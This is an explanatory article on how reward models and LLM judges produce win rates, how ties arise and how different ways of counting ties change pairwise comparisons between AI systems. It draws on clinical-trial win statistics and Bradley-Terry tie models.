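# Interpreting win rates and ties when reward models and LLM judges disagree

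## What do reward models, LLM judges and win rates measure?

Developers often need to know which of two AI systems gives better answers. A system here is any model or configuration being compared, so the two might be a new model and the one it would replace, or the same model under two sets of instructions. Open-ended requests, such as a cover letter or an explanation of a tax rule, seldom have an answer key, so developers compare the two systems' answers with each other. Both systems answer the same few hundred prompts, and an evaluator decides which answer to each prompt is better. The developer then reports a win rate, the share of prompts on which one system won.

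Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so developers commonly use one of two automatic substitutes. A reward model learns from people's past choices to give any prompt and answer a numerical score. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots, that a developer prompts to grade answers or to choose between two.

A win rate therefore measures how often one evaluator prefers a model's answers on one set of prompts. Narrow and decisive wins count equally, and a different evaluator can produce a different win rate from the same answers.

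### Reward models

The raw material of a reward model is a collection of preference pairs. Each holds a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that a person chose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction. Engineers take a language model and attach a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, r. They then fit the model to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons and turns two scores into a probability:

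P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give each answer a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that probability to 0.73, and a lead of three points raises it to 0.95. For each training pair, the program scores both answers, computes the probability the formula assigns to the person's actual choice, and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

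The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any probability. A score of 3.7 is therefore informative only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

A reward model scores each answer separately, and by convention the answer with the higher score wins. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for evaluators, also uses this convention. Ties are rare because the scores are decimal numbers with many digits, and two different texts almost never get exactly the same score. In the formula, the probability that A wins and the probability that B wins also add up to one. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that this gives ties zero probability, although they are frequent when people compare chatbots.

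Suppose A's answer scores 1.204 and B's scores 1.201. The formula gives A's answer a 50.1% chance of being preferred, but the count still gives A a full win. A soft vote records the probability, 0.501, instead. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) interpret the same probability as the preference hidden inside a reward model. Arena, a company that ranks models by public vote, uses soft votes to place new models before enough people have voted on them.

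### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no preference data of its own. The developer writes instructions, adds the prompt and the answer or answers, and reads the result. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) set out the two formats that are still standard. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer, while in pairwise comparison it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In their pairwise prompt, they instruct the judge to assess helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail impartially, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to give a short explanation before the verdict.

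Single-answer grading, like a reward model, scores each answer without reference to its rival, but its scores are much coarser. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, these grades tied 59.8% of the time. When the same model saw the same answers side by side and could still declare a tie, it did so in only 3.9% of pairs. The model could detect a difference between many of the answers it had graded equally. When the grades tied but the reference scores did not, the side-by-side format produced a winner 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of the verdicts were right.

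That result favours comparison, but comparison is more easily swayed by distracting features, which are qualities that a judge likes but that do not make an answer better. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that adding such features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences derived from separate scores. A developer who chooses the side-by-side format can therefore distinguish answers more finely but gets somewhat less robust preferences, and this trade-off matters most when two answers are close in quality.

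### The order swap

In pairwise comparison, the verdict can also depend on which answer comes first in the prompt, a problem that separate scoring cannot have. To measure this effect, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%, even though the prompt told them to disregard position.

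The remedy that Zheng and colleagues adopted is the order swap. The judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in opposite positions, and a system wins the prompt only if the judge picks it both times. Everything else becomes a tie. In detail, the two runs can combine in four ways:

| Result of the two runs | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| The same system wins both times | A win for that system |
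| The same position wins both times, so the winning system changes | A tie |
| One run gives a winner, the other a tie | A tie |
| Both runs give a tie | A tie |

When a judge sees each pair in both orders, a recorded tie can mean that it contradicted itself or that it found the answers equal. Judging each pair once, in random order, requires half as many judgements. A judge that always chose the first answer would then give each system about half the wins, whereas judging both orders would produce only ties. Over many prompts, randomising the order keeps position from helping one system, but the individual verdicts remain unreliable.

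Newer judges' verdicts still depend on the order of the answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. The rates are higher on harder material. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave four judges pairs of news summaries with nearly equal length and very similar content, and did not allow ties. Swapping the summaries changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first when the article came before both summaries and the second when it came after. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and asking the judge to reflect on each criterion separately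 cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%.

Passing the swap shows that a judge is consistent, but not that it is right. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass every time. Zarei and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a measure of self-consistency and don't use them to make claims about agreement with people.

### From a verdict to a conclusion about two systems

A verdict is an evaluator's result on one prompt: A wins, B wins or tie. The developer wants to know which system is better overall, and an evaluator can be good at judging single prompts but poor at telling which system is better, or the reverse. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) explains that checks on single verdicts count an evaluator's errors, while a conclusion about systems also depends on which system those errors favor.

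If B gives the better answer on 520 of 1,000 prompts and A on the other 480, an evaluator that gets 30% of each group wrong makes 300 mistakes but still ranks B first, by 508 wins to 492. Its mistakes shrink B's lead from 40 prompts to 16. Another evaluator makes only 40 mistakes, all on prompts where B's answer was better. It wrongly ranks A first, by 520 wins to 480, even though it is 96% accurate. Error that favours one system in this way is evaluator bias, and running more prompts does not average it out.

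Real evaluators also show that accuracy on single prompts is a poor guide to how well an evaluator will rank systems. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* compares evaluators with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. On difficult prompts, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched 56.6% of the individual votes, the lowest figure among the 29 evaluators listed. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward matched slightly more, at 57.2%. But when each reward model ranked the 20 systems behind the answers, Skywork's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from human votes, while InternLM's had a correlation of only 0.54. Ranking 20 systems of varied strength is easier than separating two similar ones, so the 0.95 correlation doesn't guarantee that Skywork would order a close pair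 correctly.

### Reference labels

Checking whether a verdict is right requires reference labels, which are mainly human votes or verified answers. Human votes record which answer people preferred. Verified answers record which answer was correct, and exist only where a program or an answer key can check, as in mathematics, coding or multiple-choice science questions. LMArena's benchmark has both, with 16,038 votes from 6,120 people and 81,760 model answers, each labeled for correctness. An evaluator can do well against one kind of label and poorly against the other. For example, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a small reward model, came fourth from the bottom in matching votes on difficult prompts but third of 16 in picking correct answers.

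Another difficulty with human votes is that people disagree with each other. When two of the experts Zheng and colleagues recruited both picked a winner, they picked the same one 81% of the time. With ties included, agreement fell to 63%, compared with 33% for random voting. People agree less on subtler questions. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, pairs of raters chose the same winner in 57.6% of cases on average, not far above the 50% a coin toss would give.

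People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they know about a person, ten participants repeated 75 of their own judgements three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the result fits the expectation that votes are least stable when the answers are close.

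This limits how well any evaluator can match single votes. Suppose, as a simplification, that each person has a settled preference on every pair and votes for it with the same probability p. Two votes by that person on the same pair then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement implies that p is 0.8. Even an evaluator that always picked the person's settled preference would match only about 80% of votes. Inconsistent voting may therefore explain part of the shortfall in LMArena's figures, where the best evaluator matched 69% of votes on difficult prompts.

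Collecting many votes reduces this kind of noise because random errors in opposite directions cancel, but it doesn't remove preferences that voters share. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. If most voters do this, collecting more votes only confirms the preference, and a reward model trained on those votes will learn it too.

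### An example with 500 prompts

An invented example shows how a reward model and an LLM judge can disagree. A developer collects answers from two systems, A and B, to the same 500 prompts. The reward model scores all 1,000 answers, and the system with the higher score wins each prompt. The LLM judge then compares each pair of answers in both orders and can declare a tie. A system wins a prompt only if the judge picks it both times. The table groups the prompts by the reward model's verdict and the judge's verdict.

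| | Judge: A wins | Judge: B wins | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: A wins | 95 | 60 | 110 | 265 |
| Reward model: B wins | 45 | 105 | 85 | 235 |
| Total | 140 | 165 | 195 | 500 |

Each cell is a number of prompts. For example, the 60 in the top row are prompts where the reward model scored A's answer higher but the judge picked B's answer in both orders. The developer has no reference labels for any of the 500 prompts.

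A leads 265 to 235 under the reward model, as the right-hand column shows. Under the judge, B leads 165 to 140, with 195 ties (bottom row).

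## How should wins, losses and ties be turned into one number?

In the example, the LLM judge gives A 140 wins, 165 losses and 195 ties. Developers usually report a single number instead of three counts, which they can compute in at least five ways. The table uses W for a system's wins, L for its losses, T for its ties and N for their total.

| Summary | Formula | A | B | Either system, if wins equalled losses |
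|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over all comparisons | W / N | 28% | 33% | 30.5% |
| Decided win rate | W / (W + L) | 45.9% | 54.1% | 50% |
| Half-credit win rate | (W + T/2) / N | 47.5% | 52.5% | 50% |
| Win-or-tie rate | (W + T) / N | 67% | 72% | 69.5% |
| Win-loss difference | (W − L) / N | −5 points | +5 points | 0 |

The summaries differ in how they count ties. A tie counts as a failure to win in the top row and as a win in the win-or-tie rate. The decided win rate leaves ties out, and the half-credit win rate counts each one as half a win. In the win-loss difference, a tie adds nothing to the numerator but counts in the denominator.

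The reward model produced no ties, so all four ways of calculating its percentages give 53% for A and 47% for B. The win-loss difference is 6 points in A's favor.

### How the summaries are related

Because T = N − W − L, the half-credit win rate simplifies:

(W + T/2) / N = (W + (N − W − L)/2) / N = 1/2 + (W − L) / (2N)

The half-credit rate is 50% plus half the win-loss difference, so A's difference of −5 points corresponds to a half-credit rate of 47.5%. The two summaries carry the same information, but any gap is twice as large on the win-loss scale. For example, an improvement in the half-credit rate from 52% to 54% is the same as an improvement in the win-loss difference from +4 to +8 points.

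The decided win rate also depends on the tie rate, t = T/N:

W / (W + L) − 1/2 = (W − L) / (2(W + L)) = (half-credit win rate − 1/2) / (1 − t)

Dropping ties thus increases a system's distance from 50%. The judge's tie rate is 39%, so A's shortfall grows from 2.5 points to 2.5/0.61, or 4.1 points. At a tie rate of 90%, dropping ties would multiply the distance by ten.

For a single pair of systems, the decided win rate, the half-credit win rate and the win-loss difference always give the same winner. Each equals its neutral value (50% for the two win rates, zero for the difference) plus a positive multiple of W − L, so a system scores above neutral exactly when it has more wins than losses. If every comparison is a tie, the decided win rate is undefined and the other two are neutral. In the example, B leads on all three measures, so the disagreement does not come from how the developer counts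 the judge's ties.

The neutral value of the other two summaries depends on the tie rate, t. Wins over all comparisons equals the half-credit rate minus t/2, and the win-or-tie rate equals the half-credit rate plus t/2. The two systems' win-or-tie rates add up to 100% plus the tie rate, and both exceed 50% whenever each system wins less than half the comparisons. For example, A's win-or-tie rate is 67%, but B's is 72%, so A wins less often than B.

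Using a different summary for each evaluator can hide a disagreement between them. Someone who favoured A could report 53% from the reward model and a 67% win-or-tie rate from the judge. A reader who took both for ordinary win rates would conclude that both evaluators preferred A. Mixing summaries can also exaggerate a disagreement. A reader who compared the reward model's 53% with A's 28% share of all the judge's comparisons might conclude that the judge strongly preferred B, although B won 25 more of the 500 prompts than A did.

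### What recent papers report

Published win rates follow several of these formulas, often under the same name. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) divides wins by all comparisons, including ties. It compares AI systems that propose research ideas, using the test scores the ideas achieve once a program carries them out. The higher score wins, after rounding to three decimals, and a tie is a win for neither side. Yu and colleagues left out of the win rates one biomedical task that had leaked its labels, so that five of the seven entries scored a perfect 1.000. Had they kept it, each perfect entry would have tied with four others, and each tie would have lowered its win rate as much as a loss.

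*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite convention. GPT-4 graded answers to 300 prompts from the paper's method and a rival method on a scale of 1 to 10, and the paper reports how often its own method did at least as well. This "Win-Tie rate" averaged 66.83%, 69.6% and 66.65% against three groups of rivals. The label makes clear that ties are included, but the size of the lead depends on the tie rate, which can't be calculated from the Win-Tie rate alone. At 66.83%, the method lost 33.17% of comparisons, so it won more often than it lost only if fewer than 33.7% were ties. For the lowest single result, 59.3%, ties would have to be below 18.6%. The method also earned the highest average reward in every setting, so the Win-Tie rate is not the only evidence for it.

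Half credit for ties is also common. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models in the Lao language, gives each side half a win for a tie. It has the judge compare every pair in both orders and averages the results, so a win in one order and a tie in the other earns 0.75. The stricter rule in the example would record a tie worth 0.5. *LaoBench* also records a tie if the judge twice returns an answer that the software cannot read. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents from people's choices between them, counts a verdict of "both unacceptable" as a tie in its ratings but keeps the label separately because it also describes quality. Half credit can therefore go to two equally good answers, two bad ones, or a pair with no readable verdict.

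A mixed rule is possible as well. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, run the judge in both orders and discard the prompts on which its two verdicts conflict. They keep declared ties in the denominator:

win rate = wins / (all comparisons − discarded comparisons)

Under this rule, A's win rate in the example would depend on how the 195 ties arose. If the judge's two verdicts conflicted every time, all 195 prompts would drop out and A would score 45.9%. If the judge declared a tie in both orders every time, the prompts would all be counted and A would score 28%.

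### Two systems against a shared baseline

The summaries that agree about a single pair of systems can disagree when developers compare several systems with one baseline, such as the current model. Suppose developers compare system X with the baseline on 100 prompts, then do the same for system Y.

| Result against the baseline | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses, ties | 30, 10, 60 | 60, 35, 5 |
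| Wins over all comparisons | 30% | 60% |
| Decided win rate | 75% | 63% |
| Half-credit win rate | 60% | 62.5% |
| Win-or-tie rate | 90% | 65% |
| Win-loss difference | +20 points | +25 points |

Both systems beat the baseline, but X has the higher decided win rate, while Y has the higher half-credit rate and win-loss difference. The rankings differ because X has many more ties. X's half-credit rate is 10 points above 50%. Dropping its 60 ties divides that margin by 0.4, the share of comparisons that were decided, so its decided win rate is 25 points above 50%. Y's half-credit rate is 12.5 points above 50%, and dropping its five ties raises that margin only to 13.2 points.

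Either ranking can be right, depending on how much weight worse answers get. Replacing the baseline with X would improve 30 answers in 100 and make 10 worse, while Y would improve 60 and make 35 worse. If better and worse answers count equally, Y comes out ahead, with a net gain of 25 against 20. If a worse answer counts twice as much as a better one, X has a net gain of 10 and Y a net loss of 10. A developer whose users would notice every worse answer may therefore prefer X.

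None of these figures determines how X would do against Y directly, because the two systems may beat the baseline on different prompts and by different margins, which the counts don't show.

### The same question in clinical trials

Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic and have argued about its treatment of ties. *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes are a powerful and patient-centric analysis* describes a method that compares every patient in the treatment group with every patient in the control group. A pair scores +1 if the treated patient did better, −1 if the control patient did better and 0 if neither did. The average score is the net benefit. Many trials compare outcomes in order of importance, such as survival and then hospital stays, and a pair ties only if the two patients tie on every outcome.

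*Sample size determination for win statistics in cluster-randomized trials* (2025) traces the net benefit to work by Buyse in 2010, the win ratio to Pocock and colleagues in 2012 and the win odds to Brunner and colleagues in 2021. Each matches one of the summaries above:

| Clinical measure | Formula | Equivalent for AI systems | Judge's result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win ratio | W / L | Decided win rate, written as odds | 0.85 |
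| Win odds | (W + T/2) / (L + T/2) | Half-credit win rate, written as odds | 0.90 |
| Net benefit | (W − L) / N | Win-loss difference | −0.05 |

A rate p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p). Even odds are 1, so 0.85 and 0.90 both mean that A lost more often than it won. An AI evaluator compares two answers to the same prompt, so a win-loss difference counts prompts. But a trial usually compares different patients, so its net benefit does not count the patients whom the treatment helped or harmed.

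The main case against ignoring ties comes from *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023). One example is TRILUMINATE, a trial of a device that repairs a leaking heart valve. The treatment group had 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties, which gave a win ratio of 1.48 but win odds of 1.28. The gap matters more in PARADISE-MI, a drug trial in heart-attack patients, where about 71% of pairs tied and the win ratio was 1.17 but the win odds were 1.05. Ajufo and colleagues conclude that ignoring ties overstates the effect, and they prefer the win odds in most cases. They add that the win ratio discards ties even in trials meant to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, where ties may be evidence that the two are comparable.

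The figure of 1.48 is correct for the pairs that had a winner but misleadingly high if applied to all pairs. The choice of measure matters mainly for estimating the size of a treatment's effect, and less for deciding whether there is any effect. *An IPCW Adjusted Win Statistics Approach in Clinical Trials* (2025) points out that tests of all three measures compare the probability of winning with the probability of losing, so they are equivalent in large samples.

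Ties also affect the net benefit. *Priority-Standardized Net Benefit* (2026) explains that the result depends on how often pairs tie on the more important outcomes, which in turn depends on how rare those events are, how long researchers can follow patients and where they set the threshold for a difference. A tie rate therefore reflects a trial's design as well as the treatment. An LLM judge's tie rate likewise depends on its instructions and on the rule for combining its verdicts from the two response orders, so two judges can have different win-loss differences even when their win rates excluding ties match.

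### Models that give ties a probability

Developers who rank many systems at once usually fit a statistical model to all the results. The Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section also works for whole systems. If each system has a rating x and a strength π = exp(x), the probability that A beats B is πA / (πA + πB). A common way to include ties is to add half of each pair's ties to each side's wins. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) presents this method alongside a tie model. *CoArena* also uses it and calls it the standard approximation. According to *CoArena*, an extra parameter for ties is appropriate when ties are frequent enough to estimate it.

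Rao and Kupper proposed such a parameter in 1967. Their model supposes that a judge perceives the gap between two competitors with some random error and declares a tie when the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, η. With ν = exp(η), the probabilities are:

P(A wins) = πA / (πA + νπB)

P(B wins) = πB / (νπA + πB)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

If the threshold is zero, ν equals 1 and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. A threshold suits any judge who sometimes cannot tell two things apart. For example, *Scalable Bayesian inference for Bradley–Terry models with ties* applies it to people who compare local wards by level of honour-based abuse.

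Davidson's model of 1970 does not use a threshold. It gives a tie its own weight beside the two strengths:

P(A wins) = πA / S

P(B wins) = πB / S

P(tie) = ν√(πAπB) / S

Here S is πA + πB + ν√(πAπB), so the three probabilities add up to one. *Producing treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria* explains that √(πAπB) is the geometric mean of the two strengths, so for a given ν a tie is most likely when the strengths are equal. A larger ν makes ties more common whatever the gap between the strengths.

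For a single pair, either model can reproduce the three counts exactly. Dividing Davidson's first probability by the second gives πA/πB = W/L, which is the win ratio. With the judge's counts from the example, A is 0.85 times as strong as B, and ν = 195/√(140 × 165) = 1.28. The strength ratio is 0.89 under the Rao-Kupper model and 0.90 under Bradley-Terry with half credit, so all three models put B ahead.

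With more than two systems, the ranking can depend on the number of tie parameters. In the example with a shared baseline, a Davidson model with a separate ν for each pair makes X 3 times as strong as the baseline and Y 1.71 times as strong. With one ν for both pairs, the best fit puts Y ahead, at 2.17 times the baseline's strength to X's 1.85. This fit matches each system's half-credit total but not its number of ties. It predicts about 33 ties for X, which had 60, and 32 for Y, which had 5. A developer who uses a tie model therefore still has to choose between the decided and half-credit rankings.

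A single tie parameter shows the same weakness on real data. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* fits the original Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 129 chatbots, where 20.4% of the comparisons were ties. Both models had errors of more than 10% on the ties. A separate parameter for each of the 3,455 pairs could fit noise, so the framework builds each pair's parameter by adding contributions from the two chatbots. This factored tie model reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the predictions of wins and losses.

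Even with the better fit, the top chatbots kept stable ranks across the 12 models in the framework's detailed comparison, while lower-ranked chatbots moved more. Allowing for correlations between chatbots' performances changed the rankings more than the treatment of ties did.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports both a Davidson rating and a win rate for 15 language models that propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence. The judge can call an answer slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Claude Opus 4.6 in rating, 1654.0 to 1652.7, but trails in win rate, 71.3% to 71.4%. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 also swap places. These reversals show that a small change in method can reorder a close pair. They may have nothing to do with ties, because the overall rating is an average over six subject areas of unequal size, while the win rate pools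 all matchups.

### Should ties be dropped?

The argument for dropping ties is that only a decided comparison favors one system over the other. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards ties from human votes for this reason. Lee measures the margin between two models as how far the win rate among decided votes is from 50%, and calls this a best-case analysis because it gives each remaining vote the most directional information. Dropping ties leaves fewer votes to count, so at the example's tie rate of 39%, a developer needs about 164 comparisons to get 100 decided ones.

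Lee also checked other ways of scoring ties, which produced smaller margins and larger estimates of the number of votes needed, but the overall conclusions held. Ties were concentrated in comparisons with small margins. Smaller margins are expected because half credit multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − t, where t is the share of ties. They alone do not mean weaker evidence, because ties also make the scores vary less.

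Dropping ties has a further advantage when evaluators differ in how readily they declare them. Suppose new instructions make the judge declare ties in a random fifth of the comparisons it previously decided. A then has 112 wins and 132 losses. The decided win rate is still 45.9%, but the win-loss difference shrinks from −5 to −4 points even though the judge's preferences have not changed.

That advantage disappears if the new ties are not a random sample of the old decisions. Suppose they replace 60 very close decisions, of which A had won 30 and B had won 30. A then has 110 wins and 135 losses, so the win-loss difference stays at −5 points while the decided win rate falls from 45.9% to 44.9%. Which summary is more stable therefore depends on which decisions become ties, and a developer usually cannot tell that from the totals.

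The strongest reason to keep ties is that the decided win rate can make a negligible difference look large. A system with 3 wins, 1 loss and 496 ties has a decided win rate of 75%. Its half-credit rate is 50.2%, which better describes what users would notice if the ties reflect answers of equal quality. But a tie can also hide a real difference. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which itself uses half credit, distinguishes ties where people have no clear preference from ties where the judge has missed a preference people do have. When the judge has missed a preference, half credit pulls the result towards 50% and understates the better system's lead.

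The decided win rate therefore shows which system the evaluator picked more often when it picked a winner. The half-credit rate and the win-loss difference show the overall effect across all prompts. Publishing the counts of wins, losses and ties lets readers calculate all three measures. A decided win rate of 45.9% could come from 140 wins, 165 losses and 195 ties, as in the example, or from 28 wins, 33 losses and 439 ties. A's half-credit rate would be 2.5 points below 50% in the first case and 0.5 points below in the second.

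## What does a tie mean?

The judge in the example called a tie on 195 of the 500 prompts, or 39%. A tie can occur because A and B answered equally well, because both failed, because the prompt was too easy to separate them, or because the judge missed a difference that people would notice. Only some of these ties are evidence about the systems, and the total doesn't show how many there are of each kind.

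### Equally good answers

The simplest tie is between two identical answers. In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had several evaluators each pick the best of seven research ideas on each of 60 topics, and experts then compared the picks. They call a tie "hard" when two evaluators picked the same idea and "soft" when the experts found two different ideas comparable. A developer can find hard ties by comparing the texts, without using an evaluator.

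Different answers can also tie because neither has a fault. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, analysed machine translations that professional translators had scored by marking errors. When they paired translations of the same sentence, 42% to 53% of the pairs had equal scores, depending on the languages. In roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of those ties, neither translation contained an error. Deutsch and colleagues expect more such ties as translation systems improve.

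When two faultless answers tie, users would gain nothing on that prompt from switching systems, but one system might still be more capable and do better on a harder prompt. To find these ties, a developer can have people or a judge grade each tied answer separately and look for pairs in which both score near the top of the scale.

### Equally bad answers

Chatbot Arena gives voters separate buttons for a tie and for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that ties made up 18.7% of almost 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, and "both are bad" made up 17.0%. Merging the two would give a tie rate of 35.7%, with nearly half of those votes rejecting both answers.

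A vote of "both are bad" does not necessarily mean that the answers are equal. Chen and colleagues model each voter as having a minimum acceptable quality and rejecting both answers when neither reaches it, even if one is clearly better. Raising the minimum therefore turns wins into votes of "both are bad".

This seems to have happened on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat and the share of votes for a winner fell. The rise persisted when they compared the same voter at different times and when they adjusted for prompt type. They conclude that voters had become harder to please. Between January and August 2024, the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points on these pairs, but the stronger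 model's share of the decided votes did not change. A tie rate that counted "both are bad" votes as ties would have risen by about as much.

A tie can mean that both answers are good or that both are bad. If both are bad, the developer may need to improve both systems before choosing between them. The options "A", "B" and "tie" don't separate these cases, but developers can do so by adding a "both are bad" option or grading the tied answers separately.

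### Easy and objective prompts

Rating systems for chatbots usually treat a draw as a sign of equal strength, so the higher-rated model loses points and the lower-rated one gains them. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this assumption is justified, using three collections of public votes. These covered about 106,000 battles between text chatbots, 24,000 between chatbots that search the web and 30,000 between models that read images. Draws made up 30% to 40% of each collection.

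Tang and colleagues went through the battles in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the update after draws made the predictions more accurate, even though the test still included draws. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% across the four rating systems they tried. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data. The absolute gain was small. With Elo ratings, for example, accuracy on the search battles rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. The result suggests that treating draws as evidence of equal strength made the ratings slightly worse.

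To find what does predict a draw, they had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity. Almost any model can answer a very easy question, and an objective question often has a single right answer that both models reach. Most other ratings made no significant difference, although the most subjective prompts produced fewer draws.

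These effects are moderate. If 35% of all battles are draws, a ratio of 1.37 means that about 48% of battles on the easiest prompts are draws, so voters still picked a winner in about half of them.

The gap between the two models' ratings mattered even less. Across all 106,000 text battles, draws were about equally common whatever the gap, except in the 10% of battles with the widest gaps, where they were 4% to 11% less common. Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence that draws depend on the prompt rather than on how evenly matched the models are.

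A weak link between tie rates and ratings is not very surprising, however, because a tie rate is a poor guide to the difference in strength between two systems, even if equal strength does make ties more likely. In the Davidson model from the previous section, ties are most likely between equals. If two equal systems tie 35% of the time, the model predicts that a system four times as strong as its opponent will win 80% of the decided battles but still tie in 30% of all battles.

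A developer can check for this kind of tie by labelling the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity and calculating the tie rate for each group. A prompt on which many systems tie is probably too easy to be useful. Adding such prompts to a test raises the tie rate even though neither system has changed.

### Verdicts that flip under the order swap

When a developer has an LLM judge compare each pair in both orders, a tie may only mean that the judge's pick changed with the order. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such ties hide a real difference. They asked four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. People had already graded the passages, and one passage in every pair had a better grade. The models had to pick a winner, and Yu and colleagues recorded a tie when swapping the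 passages changed the pick.

The models tied on 24% to 45% of the pairs, depending on the model and the year of the data. Human graders had rated one passage higher in every tied pair, so each tie missed a difference. Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was not relevant, the models tied nearly a third of the time. When they picked the same passage in both orders, they were right 85% to 93% of the time, so most of their errors were ties rather than consistent preferences for the worse passage.

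Yu and colleagues take a flip to mean that the model treats the two passages as equally relevant. A simple model of position bias suggests a weaker interpretation. Let d be the advantage the judge perceives in A's answer, negative if B's looks better, and let b be a bonus it gives to whichever answer comes first.

- With A first, the judge picks A if d + b is above zero.
- With B first, the judge picks A if d − b is above zero.

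A wins both runs only if the perceived difference d is greater than the judge's position bias b, and B wins both only if d is less than −b. If the difference is smaller, the verdict flips when the order is swapped, which counts as a tie. A judge with a strong position bias will therefore tie answers even when it perceives a large difference between them, and two judges with the same view of the answers can have different tie rates because their position biases differ.

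The judge's confidence doesn't predict which verdicts will flip. In Yu and colleagues' study, the models gave their pick a probability above 0.95 in both orders on about 75% of the tied pairs, even though the two picks contradicted each other. The reliable check is to keep both verdicts for every prompt and count the flips separately from the ties the judge declared.

Random variation can also change a verdict. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models compare pairs of arguments. They ran each comparison three times and recorded a tie if no verdict had a majority. The verdict varied between runs in no more than 7.75% of cases, so this rule can explain few of their ties. Repeating some comparisons in the same order lets a developer estimate how many flips come from chance and how many from position.

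### Coarse scoring scales

A judge that grades each answer separately ties two answers whenever it gives them the same grade. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 produced far more ties this way than when it compared the same answers directly. The reference scores make it possible to check how many of the ties from separate grading were real.

Single grading produced about 4,190 ties, of which only about one in eight was also a tie in the reference. In the other 3,662, the reference scores favoured one answer, sometimes by a wide margin. When GPT-5 compared those pairs directly, its accuracy rose from 66.3% where the reference scores were close together to 94.1% where they were far apart.

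This kind of tie reflects the grading scale and is not evidence that the systems are equal. A developer can detect the problem by counting how many different grades the judge uses, then compare the tied answers side by side to see how many of the ties disappear.

Breaking ties with another measurable feature is less reliable. When Landesberg used answer length to help recalibrate five judges' scores, many ties disappeared. But among the pairs with different scores, agreement with the reference fell by an average of 3.7 points, because a longer answer is not necessarily better.

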